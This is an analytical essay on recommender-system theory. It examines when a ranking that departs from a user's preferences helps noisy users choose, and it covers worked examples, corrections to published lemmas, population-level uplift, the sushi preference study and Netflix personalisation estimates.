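If i and j are among the user's least valued options, no option is worth less than i, so no term can be negative. The swap then helps as long as the user can tell i and j apart to some degree and some other option is worth more. If i is the user's most valued option, no option is worth more, so no term can be positive. Demoting the best option below a less valued one therefore always harms the user.

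In top-item recovery, these two rules are enough to find the best and worst targets, which is Theorem 2. The best option should come first, since any swap that moves it down does harm. All the other options have the same value, zero, so each swap that puts a worse one above a better one helps. We can keep making such swaps until the other options are in reverse order. The best target is therefore

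(1, m, m − 1, …, 2),

and the same argument in reverse gives the worst one:

(2, 3, …, m, 1).

Song and colleagues extend the result to users who value several options equally and the rest not at all. The best target then lists the valued options first and the others in reverse order.

The next table applies the theorems to the example in which both the algorithm and the user are noisy, with φ = 1.

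| Algorithm's target | Option 1 is on the menu | User picks option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 88% | 68.3% |
| (1, 3, 2, 4) | 88% | 72.5% |
| (1, 3, 4, 2) | 88% | 75.0% |
| (1, 4, 3, 2) | 88% | 77.8% |
| (2, 1, 3, 4) | 69% | 52.2% |
| (2, 3, 4, 1) | 12% | 9.2% |

The first four rows are a chain of swaps among the worthless options, and each swap adds an inversion and helps the user. These targets all put option 1 on the menu equally often, so the whole gain comes from weaker competition. The last two rows move option 1 down. A single swap at the top lowers the user's result by 16 points compared with the aligned target, more than the 9.4 points that reversing all the other options can gain. The worst target lowers it by 59 points. For this user, ranking the favourite correctly matters much more than ordering the other options well.

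### When the algorithm is unsure too

An algorithm that could always identify the user's best option could show it alone, and the user would get it every time. In the route example, such an app would have no reason to show route 3. The case for a misaligned menu is stronger when the algorithm also makes mistakes. In the example with noise on both sides, an algorithm that targets the right favourite and shows only one option delivers option 1 in 64.4% of cases, as often as the user finds it alone. With a menu of two, the user finds it in 68.3% of cases if the algorithm is aligned and 77.8% if its target is the misaligned ranking (1, 4, 3, 2).

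Even when an algorithm and a user are aiming for the same ranking, the user can find the best option more often by choosing from the algorithm's shortlist than either would alone. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023), on which Song and colleagues build, gives the example of a doctor who chooses a diagnosis from an algorithm's shortlist. The doctor has learned things from talking to the patient, the algorithm draws on large amounts of data, and each sometimes gets the order wrong. Donahue and colleagues prove that the combination always does better than either alone if the shortlist has two options and both rankings follow the Mallows model with equal accuracy and independent errors.

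The proof matches each case in which the algorithm and doctor together do better than the algorithm alone with a case in which they do worse. Suppose that option 1 is the best of three options, and that the algorithm ranks them (3, 1, 2) and the doctor ranks them (1, 2, 3). The algorithm alone would choose option 3, but the doctor corrects the choice to option 1. Swapping options 1 and 3 in both rankings gives (1, 3, 2) for the algorithm and (3, 2, 1) for the doctor. The algorithm alone would now choose correctly, but the doctor changes the choice to option 3.

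There are as many good cases as bad ones, so collaboration would bring no benefit if every ranking were equally likely. But the good case here has two inversions across the two rankings and its bad counterpart has four, so with φ = 1 the good case is about seven times as likely. Donahue and colleagues show that with a shortlist of two and equal accuracy, a good case is never less likely than its bad counterpart and is sometimes more likely.

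Weak rivals also explain this result. The doctor easily corrects the algorithm because it mistakenly promoted option 3, which the doctor is unlikely to choose. An aligned algorithm makes such easily corrected mistakes only by chance. Its most common mistake is to put option 2 first, which is also the user's most common mistake. An algorithm with the target (1, 4, 3, 2) most often errs by putting option 4 first, which the user can usually correct. Song and colleagues summarise the benefit of misalignment as the algorithm making "different mistakes" from the user's.

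Donahue and colleagues prove that when an algorithm shows a user two of three options, the user can benefit even if the algorithm is somewhat less accurate than they are. A user who would find the best option 74.2% of the time alone (φ = 1.3) finds it 74.3% of the time with an algorithm that would find it only 66.5% of the time alone (φ = 1). This gain is close to zero, but it is larger when the algorithm's accuracy is closer to the user's.

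When the algorithm is more accurate than the user, pairing them can improve much less on the algorithm alone. If the algorithm alone would be right 70.6% of the time and the user alone 66.5%, the pair is right 70.5% of the time, slightly less than the algorithm alone. The user's accuracy matters more because the user makes the final choice. Once the algorithm nearly always shortlists the best option, making it more accurate adds little, but a more accurate user still picks the best option more often.

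All of this depends on the user forming an independent view. Donahue and colleagues also prove that if the user takes the algorithm's displayed order as the true one and makes errors relative to it, the user and algorithm together always do worse than the algorithm alone.

### When the other options are worth something

Top-item recovery is an extreme case, because a user who misses the best option usually gets something of value. Theorem 1 doesn't settle what happens when the algorithm swaps two options in the middle of the user's order. Some of the lost probability then goes to better options and some to worse ones.

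Song and colleagues give an example in which such a swap still helps. Four options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 points, and a Mallows user with φ = 1 chooses between two of them. The aligned algorithm has the target (1, 2, 3, 4), and the misaligned one has (1, 3, 2, 4). Each shows the user two of the top three options in its target, most often the top two. The user averages 73.6 points from a menu of options 1 and 2, and 84.6 from a menu of options 1 and 3, which the misaligned algorithm shows more often than the aligned one does. The user picks option 1 more often from the menu with option 3. This outweighs option 3 being worth one point less than option 2, because a mistake loses about 98 points with either menu.

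The four films are closer together, at 10, 6, 5 and 0 points. Suppose a Plackett-Luce user with β = 4 chooses among them.

| Films the user chooses from | Chance of picking film 1 | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57.6% | 7.85 |
| 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 8.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 77.7% | 8.89 |
| 1 and 4 | 92.4% | 9.24 |

The menu with the worthless film is still the best one. Picking the wrong film from it loses the user 10 points, compared with 4 for film 2, but this happens only 8% of the time instead of 27%. Showing film 3 instead of film 2 makes the user slightly worse off, because they pick film 3 by mistake nearly as often and lose more when they do. Replacing film 2 therefore helps the user if the replacement is clearly bad, but not if it is only a little worse.

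Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with four options, a menu of two and noise on both sides. When the options had nearly the same value, the algorithm's order made little difference. As the gaps grew, the aligned target was best at first. But once option 1 was worth far more than the rest, every other target that ranked it first did better than the aligned one under the Mallows model.

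### Evidence from narrowed menus

Research on decision support has reached a similar result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who have to choose the correct label for a case from a set that an algorithm supplies. In one example, labels 1, 2 and 3 are correct with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can tell label 2 from label 3 perfectly but often confuses either of them with label 1, and is guessing when label 1 is correct.

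A set that follows the order of likelihood has to include label 1 before any other label. The best such set contains all three labels, and the expert is right 49% of the time. If the set contains only labels 2 and 3, the expert is right 60% of the time, because they are wrong only when label 1, the most likely answer, is correct. In Song and colleagues' model, removing the best option could never help the user, because there is no doubt about which option is best. In both models, though, the best set depends on which options the person confuses, and a ranking by quality or likelihood doesn't contain that information.

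De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They offer a simpler method that adds labels one at a time, using data on how often experts confuse each pair of labels. By their estimate, experts are never less accurate with these sets than with sets that add labels in order of likelihood.

Narrowing people's options can also help them, according to experimental evidence. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored the possible actions, and the system let players choose only among those with scores close to the best. With the most effective cutoff, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent,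 which itself did much better than unaided players. This fits the finding of Donahue and colleagues that a person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone. The experiment does not test misalignment, because the menus followed the AI agent's own order and the system never included a poor action to make the choice easier.

The models assume that removing rivals from a menu doesn't change how well the user judges the remaining options. Psychologists have tested something close to this by adding a third option to a choice between two others, and their results conflict. In an experiment with 31 people, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports that a valuable third option made people worse at choosing the better of the other two, even though they could not choose the third. If this is right, strong rivals do harm even when people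 don't pick them, which would strengthen the case for weak ones. But the experiment was an attempt to replicate earlier work that had found the opposite. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative in human value-learning* notes that researchers have reported effects in both directions, and that some failed to replicate or changed direction when others reanalysed the data.

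Based on their results, Song and colleagues suggest that designers should perhaps personalise less when people are unsure of their own preferences, and that users might sometimes limit personalisation, for instance by deleting cookies. The theorems support this only in part. They favour an algorithm that ranks the user's favourite correctly and disagrees with the user about the options they value least. Users who delete their cookies cannot control which inversions they get. The new ranking may well move their favourite down, and in the four-option example a single swap of that kind reduced welfare by more than all the helpful swaps together could raise it.

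## When does the benefit of disagreement disappear?

Replacing a tempting option on the menu with one that is easier to reject does not harm a noisy user if both are worthless. But if the tempting option is fairly good, the user loses little by picking it by mistake and a lot by picking its weak replacement.

On a menu of two, let r be the better option and i its rival. Compared with always getting r, the user loses on average

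(v(r) − v(i)) × P(i above r),

which is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show that the welfare loss from any set of options has this form: each option's shortfall from the best one, multiplied by the chance that people choose it, and added up. Replacing i with a worse option j therefore helps only if the smaller chance of a mistake makes up for its higher cost.

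### How good the second-best option can be

Suppose that the best of four options is worth 1, the second-best v and the worst 0. An algorithm that makes no random errors shows a Mallows user either options 1 and 2 or options 1 and 4. The two menus are equally good when

v = 1 − P(4 above 1) / P(2 above 1).

If v is higher than this, the user does better with the aligned menu of options 1 and 2.

| User's accuracy (φ) | Picks 2 over 1 | Picks 4 over 1 | Break-even v |
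|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 23.6% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 8.3% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.6% | 0.95 |

The noisiest user in the table picks the worst option almost a quarter of the time, so a weak rival does little to prevent mistakes. As φ approaches zero, the user picks each option half the time regardless of its value, and the break-even value falls to zero. The most accurate user almost never picks option 4 but picks option 2 in about one case in eight. For this user, the weak rival is better unless the second-best option is nearly as good as the best.

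In the film example, the values of 10, 6, 5 and 0 correspond to a v of 0.6. At accuracy 1, the user averages 9.17 points with films 1 and 4 and 8.92 with films 1 and 2. At accuracy 0.5, the averages are 7.64 and 8.49. A designer who thinks the two accuracies are equally likely should choose the aligned menu, films 1 and 2, because it loses 0.25 points at accuracy 1 but gains 0.85 at accuracy 0.5.

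The break-even value is lower if the algorithm makes mistakes too, because option 1 is then sometimes missing from the menu and the user needs something good to fall back on. If the user and the algorithm both have an accuracy of 1 and the targets are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 3, 2), the break-even value falls from 0.69 to between 0.51 and 0.61, depending on the value of the third option. For the films, the misaligned ranking's gain of 0.25 points becomes a loss of about 0.02.

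### Conditions for a Mallows user

Song and colleagues look for general rules about swaps that put a worse option j above a better option i in the algorithm's target. Their extensions of Theorem 1 assume a menu of two options. Such a swap can help only when the menu also contains an option better than i, because otherwise it replaces the best option on the menu and makes the user worse off.

Lemma 2 gives a condition under which the swap harms a Mallows user. As printed, it is

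v(1) − v(i) ≤ (j − i) / (exp(φ(j − i)) − 1).

The left side is a gap in value, but the right side is a pure number. Multiplying every value by 100 would change whether the condition holds, even though the user's preferences and choices would stay the same. The appendix does not rescale the values to prevent this. Its proof instead requires

v(1) − v(i) ≤ (v(i) − v(j)) / (exp(φ(j − i)) − 1),

so the last factor in the printed formula should be the gap in value between the two options, not the gap in rank.

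A simple example supports the correction. Suppose the four options are worth 1, 0, 0 and 0, φ is 0.5, and options 2 and 4 are swapped. The right side of the printed condition is 1.16 and the left side is 1, so by that condition the swap should do harm. But Theorem 1 implies that swapping two worthless options helps, and the user picks option 1 from the new menu 76% of the time instead of 62%. The corrected condition for harm does not hold here, because options 2 and 4 have the same value.

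Under the corrected lemma, the aligned ranking is better when option i is nearly as good as the best option or when the user's choices are very noisy. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the swap may do harm even when the condition isn't met. In the four-option case at accuracy 1, the lemma guarantees harm only if v is at least 0.86, although the aligned menu is already better from 0.69.

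Lemma 3 gives a condition under which the swap helps. Some option must be worth many times as much as option i, and the algorithm must often show the two together. If the swap affects only menus that contain option 1, the condition becomes

v(1) / v(i) ≥ exp(φj) / (1 − exp(−φ(j − i + 1))).

In Song and colleagues' Example 3, the options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 points, and swapping options 2 and 3 helps a user with an accuracy of 1. Option 1 is worth 50 times as much as option 2, and they calculate that a ratio of about 32 would be enough for the swap to help. Comparing the expected losses directly shows that the swap would still help if option 2 were worth 42 points.

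The lemma's condition is far stricter than necessary for more accurate users. At accuracy 2, it guarantees a benefit from swapping options 2 and 4 only if option 1 is worth about 3,000 times as much as option 2, while the break-even ratio is 1.05.

For very noisy users, the printed condition is too lenient. Suppose the options are worth 20, 1, 0 and 0, φ is 0.1, and the misaligned menu swaps options 2 and 3. The ratio is 20, well above the 7.4 that the condition requires, but the user still averages less from the misaligned menu (10.83 points) than from the aligned one (10.97). Song and colleagues avoid this problem in their verbal summary, which says that the user needs a "non-trivial" level of accuracy.

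### Conditions for a Plackett-Luce user

For a Plackett-Luce user with noise β, if the rival is worth x points less than the best option, the expected loss is

x / (exp(x/β) + 1).

This rises with x until x is about 1.28β and then falls. A rival that is almost as good does little harm because the user loses little by picking it, and a much worse one does little harm because the user rarely picks it.

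Lemma 4 follows from the rising part of this curve. The swap harms the user if

v(1) − v(j) ≤ 1.27β.

Even option j is then close enough to the best option that a worse rival would increase the expected loss. Because β is in the same units as the values, this condition doesn't depend on the scale used to measure them.

With β = 4, the rival that harms the user most is worth about 5 points less than film 1. Film 3 is 5 points worse than film 1, so replacing film 2 with film 3 made this user slightly worse off, while replacing it with the worthless film 4 helped. Film 2 would have to be worth about 8 points instead of 6 for the aligned menu to do as well as films 1 and 4. If β is above about 7.9, Lemma 4 covers every possible swap, and no film is bad enough to make a misaligned ranking worthwhile.

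Lemma 5 gives a sufficient condition for a benefit. If only menus with option 1 change, it is

v(1) / v(i) ≥ 2 / (1 − exp(−(v(i) − v(j))/β)).

The best option must therefore be worth more than twice as much as option i, and the user must be able to tell i from j. Swapping films 2 and 4 helps, but the lemma does not apply because the required ratio is 2.57 and the actual ratio is 1.67. Lemma 4 does not apply either. The two lemmas leave a wide range of cases unsettled, and for those we have to compare the expected losses directly.

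Lemmas 3 and 5 both use ratios of values, so they also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every film's value would bring the ratios close to 1 without changing which menu is better. The lemmas are most informative when the worst option is worth zero.

### Putting the conditions together

Song and colleagues summarise their results in a table, simplified here. Each entry shows which ranking they expect to serve the user better.

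| Options swapped | Highly noisy user | More accurate user |
|---|---|---|
| The best option and a worse one | Aligned | Aligned |
| Two options nearly as good as the best | Aligned | Aligned |
| Two options below the top, far apart in rank | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Two of the least valued options | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The third row also requires some other option to be worth far more than the two that swap places. The second row does not always hold for accurate users. For example, if the top three options are worth 1, 0.95 and 0.9, a user with an accuracy of 2 gets an average of 0.994 from a menu of options 1 and 2, and 0.997 from a menu of options 1 and 3. The misaligned menu is better, but the difference is too small to matter much.

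No ordering of algorithms from best to worst holds for every user. In Example 2, one algorithm ranks ten options as the user does, and another reverses the bottom five. Which one serves the user better depends on how accurate the user and the algorithms are.

Song and colleagues simulated four options and a menu of two, with values falling by a constant proportion from each option to the next and both accuracies set at 0.5. The target (1, 4, 3, 2) did better than the aligned one once each option was worth less than about a quarter of the one above it. When they repeated the simulations with Plackett-Luce noise, targets that ranked option 1 first soon did better than those that did not. But as the value of option 1 rose further relative to the others, the algorithm almost always showed it and the user almost always picked it, so the order of the other options stopped mattering.

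A user with one outstanding option therefore benefits from a misaligned ranking only if they judge options accurately enough to reject weak alternatives but still make enough errors to mistake a strong alternative for the best option.

### Showing the best option alone

The benefit also disappears if the designer knows which option is best and can show it alone. Manski and Sheshinski call it an "obvious result" that a planner should mandate the best option if everyone has the same known preferences, however irrational people are.

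Designers cannot always choose the length of the menu. A search page has to show several results, and Donahue and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an algorithm could force a doctor to accept a particular diagnosis. The result is therefore still relevant to menus of a fixed length, but where the length can vary, shortening the menu may be the better remedy. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people were more accurate on three tasks when the number of answers they were shown varied with the model's certainty than when it was fixed, although both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often. The variable sets were also shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference.

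Another reply is that the designer may be unsure which option is best. This is a good reason to offer a choice, but not necessarily to include a weak option. Suppose only the best option has value and the designer is unsure whether it is A or B. A user with an accuracy of 1 picks correctly between A and B 73% of the time. If the designer shows A with a clearly bad option, the user succeeds 92% of the time when A is best and never when B is best. That menu is better than offering A and B only if the designer is at least 80% sure of A, and in that case showing A alone is better still.

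*Matching with Choice* (2025), which models how to offer patients a choice of healthcare providers, also supports menus of close rivals. When several providers look about equally good to the designer, offering more than one lets patients use what they know about their own preferences. (The cost in that setting is that patients may compete for the same provider.)

Song and colleagues find a large benefit when the algorithm makes errors, but those errors occur around a target ranking that already puts the right option first. An algorithm that is unsure of the user's order cannot create such a target by reversing its own list. If an aligned algorithm with an accuracy of 1 shows the first and last options in its noisy ranking, a user with the same accuracy finds the best option 59% of the time, compared with 68% when shown the algorithm's top two and 64% when choosing alone. The user does worse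 because leaving out the second option too often removes their favourite, even though the last option is usually a weak alternative.

The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing between existing algorithms than for designing one from uncertain data. A designer may also need a menu because several users with different favourites share one ranking.

### What the designer has to know

The result applies to particular target orders and does not imply that errors in general help. In top-item recovery with four options, a menu of two and an accuracy of 1 on both sides, two options in the aligned target can be swapped in six ways. Three of these swaps raise the user's chance of finding the best option and three lower it, but the harmful swaps have much larger effects than the helpful ones. A swap chosen at random lowers the chance from 68% to 51% on average. A completely random target lowers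 it to 42%, well below the 64% that the user achieves alone.

The best reply is that designers can protect the user's favourite and allow disagreement only among options the user values little, instead of choosing at random. But this requires them to know the favourite, roughly what the other options are worth to the user, and how often the user confuses the options. Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners usually know this much. A choice shows only that someone likes the chosen option at least as much as the others on offer, and even that inference is unreliable if people make mistakes.

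They illustrate the problem using two medical treatments, one that would succeed for 60% of patients and another that would succeed for 70%. If patients choose for themselves, the success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, depending on how good they are at choosing the treatment that works for them. The success rate of each treatment is therefore not enough to determine whether offering both is wise.

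### When users read the menu in order

Song and colleagues' model leaves out position bias. Adding it does not necessarily remove the benefit, because the best misaligned target still ranks the user's favourite first.

Suppose the user takes the first item shown half the time and otherwise chooses as before. In top-item recovery with an accuracy of 1 on both sides, the target (1, 4, 3, 2) now gives a 71% chance of finding the best option, against 66% for the aligned target. The advantage is half what it was without position bias. It would disappear if the user always took the first item, since both targets put option 1 there equally often.

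Position bias does more damage if the second-best option has value. When the misaligned algorithm ranks the wrong option first, that option is usually option 4, and the user may take it without looking further. If the third option is worthless, the break-even value for the second falls from 0.51 to 0.24.

The user's judgement may also shift towards the displayed order. Donahue and colleagues simulated this for five options and an aligned algorithm as accurate as the user. The user and algorithm together could still do better than either alone if the shift was small or the menu was short. With a strong shift, it could be best to show only one option, so the menu could not include a weak rival that helps the user.

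### Experiments on menus

Experiments with people support parts of the mechanism. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people labelled images by choosing from sets of possible answers. When the set contained the right answer, people were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the images were very easy. This agrees with the research on choice overload the paper cites, which suggests that more alternatives make decisions harder.

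Their system shortened a set by removing the labels it ranked least likely. The smaller sets therefore kept the strongest rivals and dropped the weak ones, which is the opposite of the swap that Song and colleagues recommend. The improvement suggests that lengthening a menu with weak options can do harm. It does not show whether a weak option is better than a strong one in a menu of fixed length.

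The simulations by De Toni and colleagues come closer to the proposed mechanism. In some of them, the researchers' method used data on experts' confusions to build sets of labels. These sets were larger overall than standard ones, but two to three times less likely to contain both the correct label and the label that experts most often mistook for it. The researchers then used data on the mistakes that real people made with distorted photographs to simulate an expert. On the most distorted photographs, this expert was right 87.4% of the time with the new sets, 86.0% with the best standard sets and 60.3% without help. On the least distorted photographs, the expert did equally well with the new sets and the best standard sets.

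These figures show what would happen if people followed the simulation's choice rule. When a label is missing from the set, the rule divides that label's probability among the remaining labels in proportion to how often the expert would choose them unaided. Removing a tempting wrong answer therefore improves accuracy by assumption, provided the right answer remains in the set. The method also used this rule to select its sets, an advantage it might not have with real experts.

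The conflicting psychological experiments on third options test only the assumption that a user's comparison of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. In the experiment in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, the third option was visible for a tenth of a second before a signal marked it as unavailable, and people then had 1.5 seconds to choose. One explanation for the harm that valuable third options sometimes do is divisive normalisation. According to *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, the brain represents each option's value relative to the total value of everything present. A valuable third option would then make the other two seem closer in value.

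A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look more attractive. Decoys would violate the same assumption, and they could strengthen or weaken the case for a misaligned menu, depending on which option they favour.

None of these studies tests the theorem directly. A direct test would keep the user's best option and the menu length fixed, replace a close rival with a weak option, and measure the value of what the user chooses. It would also need to vary the close rival's value, since the theory predicts that the weak option stops helping once the rival is good enough.

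## What happens when one ranking serves many people?

A ranking can match one user's true preference ordering exactly, but not the orderings of two users who disagree about any pair of options, because one of them must see that pair in the wrong order. If their orderings differ on d pairs, the inversions the two users see in a shared ranking add up to at least d. Best-seller lists and average ratings give everyone the same order, and even a personalised recommender does so for users it lacks the data to tell apart.

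These inversions don't have to harm anyone. Suppose Ana values films 1 to 4 at 10, 6, 5 and 0 points, while Ben values them at 0, 5, 6 and 10. Their orderings are exact opposites, so any shared ranking has a total of six inversions across the two of them. If both are careful users who choose from a menu of two, the ranking (1, 4, 2, 3) still gives each of them their favourite. Hasty users take the first film, so they can't both get their favourite. If film 1 comes first, Ana gets 10 points and Ben gets none. Film 2 is neither user's favourite, but putting it first gives Ana 6 points and Ben 5, for a total of 11 instead of 10.

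For careful users, a shared menu becomes a problem when they have more favourites between them than it has places. If Cara joins them and likes film 2 best, a menu of two has to leave out somebody's favourite.

### Total welfare and uplift

Song and colleagues extend their model to a population with several types of user. Users of the same type share a true preference ordering. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and gets an expected value of E[uᵢ] from the menu, total welfare is

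Σ pᵢ × E[uᵢ], summed over all types.

Adding up points across people makes sense only if a point represents the same value for each of them. Song and colleagues assume that everyone gets the same value from their favourite option, the same value from their second favourite, and so on. They acknowledge that people differ in how picky they are.

Uplift, the condition that every type does better with the recommender than alone, can conflict with maximizing total welfare. Suppose 99% of users share one set of tastes and 1% have completely different ones. The menu with the highest total welfare suits the 99%, and the other 1% may do worse with it than they would alone. Uplift rules out that harm, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. A recommender that makes everyone a hundredth of a point better off achieves uplift, but one that makes 99% of users 5 points better off and the rest a hundredth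 of a point worse off does not.

In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, requiring uplift lowered total welfare only slightly. Six options were worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 points, and users disagreed only about the order of the top three. The largest loss, from 0.989 to 0.954, came when most users had the same order.

Disagreement about worthless options causes no conflict. Song and colleagues prove that a recommender as accurate as its users helps every type if it agrees with them about the options they value. The result requires a menu that contains at least two options and leaves out at least one.

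### Why the best menu for total welfare never varies

If a noisy algorithm shows menu S with probability P(S), and that menu gives the population a total welfare of W(S), the expected total is

Σ P(S) × W(S), summed over all menus.

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest W(S). An algorithm that always shows the menu with the largest W(S) therefore does at least as well as any noisy one. This is the first part of Song and colleagues' Theorem 3.

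The case against noise holds only if the designer can also choose the target. Song and colleagues give the example of an algorithm whose top two options have value for only 1% of users. Without noise, it always shows those two, and the other 99% get nothing of value. Noise would sometimes put something useful to them on the menu, although changing the target would be better.

The second part of Theorem 3 is that finding the best target is NP-hard, even in top-item recovery. The proof uses a problem known to be hard, finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them. Each point becomes an option, and also a type of user whose favourite is that option. That user ranks options linked to the favourite just below it, where they are easily confused with it, and ranks unlinked options far lower. The best menu then consists of favourites that nobody confuses with one another,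 so finding it would also solve the network problem.

This is less of an obstacle when menus are short. With 20 options and a menu of three, a computer can evaluate all 1,140 possible menus. Song and colleagues also put the problem into a standard form for optimisation software, which solved all their test cases in under three minutes, including one set with 20 options and up to 720 types of user.

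Song and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that it is NP-hard to determine whether any algorithm achieves uplift. Here each type values two options, and the menu must include at least one of them for every type. They add that this is equally hard for a menu of fixed length, but their proof does not establish this, because it relies on the hardness of a problem that becomes easy once the number of points to choose is fixed. They do show that when the length is fixed, a designer can quickly check whether a given algorithm achieves uplift.

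Both theorems assume that the designer knows how common each set of preferences is. In practice the designer has to learn this as well.

### When noise helps every group

Uplift may require noise, even though noise can't improve on the best total. Song and colleagues show this in Lemma 7 with three types of user, whose favourites are options 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The menu has two places, so an algorithm without noise always leaves out the favourite of at least one type, and in top-item recovery those users get nothing.

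Suppose there are 20 options, the groups are the same size, and the users judge so poorly that their choices are almost random. The table shows how often each group finds its favourite. The noisy algorithm draws its rankings from a Mallows model with the target (1, 2, 3, …), in which each extra pair of options that is out of the target order halves a ranking's probability.

| What users see | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
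|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 options | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always options 1 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Two options from the noisy algorithm | 38% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| Options 1, 2 and 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two of the three favourites, in rotation | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The noisy algorithm achieves uplift but lowers the average from 33% to 27%, partly because it sometimes shows options that nobody wants. It also works only with a long list of options. With only five options and the same noise, group 3 would find its favourite 17% of the time, compared with 20% alone.

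If the menu can be longer, noise is unnecessary. Song and colleagues prove in Lemma 8 that in top-item recovery, showing each person's favourite and nothing else achieves uplift, and gives the highest total of any noiseless algorithm that does so. The menu must leave out at least one option, and it could become very long if tastes vary widely.

Rotation, which is also random, does as well here without lengthening the menu or wasting a place on it. Song and colleagues' algorithms cannot rotate because their noise always centres on a single ranking. The case for randomness in Lemma 7 is therefore a case for giving each group a turn, which ordinary noise does only crudely. Even with rotation, one group's favourite is missing on any single visit.

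Song and colleagues expect small amounts of noise to do little harm in many cases, because an unusual option helps the people who want it and most others will recognise that it is not for them. They also suggest lowering the temperature of generative AI tools, a setting that controls how random the output is, where opinions are more diverse. Lemma 7 supports the opposite, since noise is most useful when one menu cannot hold everyone's favourites.

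### The sushi study

To see how these goals conflict in real preference data, Song and colleagues used about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They kept five kinds and looked for the best menu of three. The data don't show how much each person liked each kind, so the researchers gave each person's favourite 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. They treated the reported rankings as correct and simulated mistakes by adding Mallows noise.

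The study compared three algorithms, none of which made random errors. The first maximised total welfare, the second followed the most common ranking, and the third maximised "uplift", here meaning the number of people who gain rather than the stricter condition that every type gains.

The algorithm that maximised total welfare helped far fewer people than the other two at most levels of user accuracy. The one that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. Song and colleagues call it the majority algorithm, but only 126 people (2.5%) had that exact ranking. It took the 33 most common rankings to cover half the population. With five kinds of sushi, there are 120 possible rankings but only ten possible menus of three, so an algorithm can suit many people whose rankings differ from the one it follows.

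As users became more accurate, total welfare rose under two of the algorithms but eventually fell under the third, which maximised the number of people who gain. Past a certain level of accuracy, all three algorithms helped a smaller share of people.

Highly accurate users can gain little from a short menu because they would find their favourite without it. If the menu leaves out their favourite, they lose about a point or more. At an accuracy of 3, someone whose top three kinds are all on the menu gains only about 0.0004 points, so small numerical errors could change how many highly accurate users count as gaining.

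The data cannot show how much of the variety in the rankings comes from different tastes and how much from mistakes in reporting them. Treating the steps between ranks as equal is also an assumption. If people cared far more about their favourite than about the rest, they would lose more when it was left off the menu.

### Who bears the errors

So far we have assumed that the designer knows which options each group wants. A recommender that has to infer this will make mistakes, and they tend to fall on people with unusual tastes, even if the recommender is designed only to serve its users.

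*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a population with a majority and a minority that prefer different content. The algorithm receives a noisy signal of each person's group and shows the content that person is more likely to want. The person gets 1 point for seeing their group's preferred content and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the signal averages 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, with a standard deviation of κ in both groups. If the minority is a share α of the population, the algorithm does best by showing minority content whenever the signal is below

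1/2 + κ² ln(α / (1 − α)).

Since α is less than one half, the logarithm is negative. More noise therefore lowers the cutoff, and the algorithm demands stronger evidence before it treats anyone as part of the minority. The chance that a minority user gets the right content is

Φ(1/(2κ) + κ ln(α / (1 − α))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The paper's own version halves the last term, which does not follow from this cutoff.) With a minority of 20%, the results are as follows.

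| Noise (κ) | Minority users served correctly | Majority users served correctly | Minority content as a share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | 16% |
| 1 | 19% | 97% | 6% |

When κ rises from 0.5 to 1, the minority does much worse and the majority does slightly better, because the algorithm classifies more people as majority. This policy still maximizes total welfare. Each person's chance of getting the right content is as high as the signal allows, but the data are too poor to identify most of the minority.

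Haupt proves that whenever the noise is symmetric between the groups, minority content gets at most the minority's share of the population. With asymmetric noise, it can get up to twice that share. Suppose the minority is 20% of users, and a signal picks out all of them but also a quarter of the majority. The users who send this signal are then split evenly between the groups, so showing them all minority content suits as many of them as showing them all majority content. If the algorithm shows them minority content, every minority user is served correctly, but only 75% of the majority is. Which group bears more of the errors therefore depends on how well the recommender measures each group's tastes, as well as on the groups' sizes.

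### One popular list for everyone

Researchers at Netflix have estimated what would happen if the service showed all its users the same popular titles. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of how users choose what to watch to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US users, then simulated replacing the current recommender with three simpler ones. One uses matrix factorisation, an older method that personalises recommendations by finding patterns in who watched what.

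| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches something on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles dominate. By these estimates, a shared list of popular titles would raise engagement over random titles by only about a quarter as much as the current recommender does.

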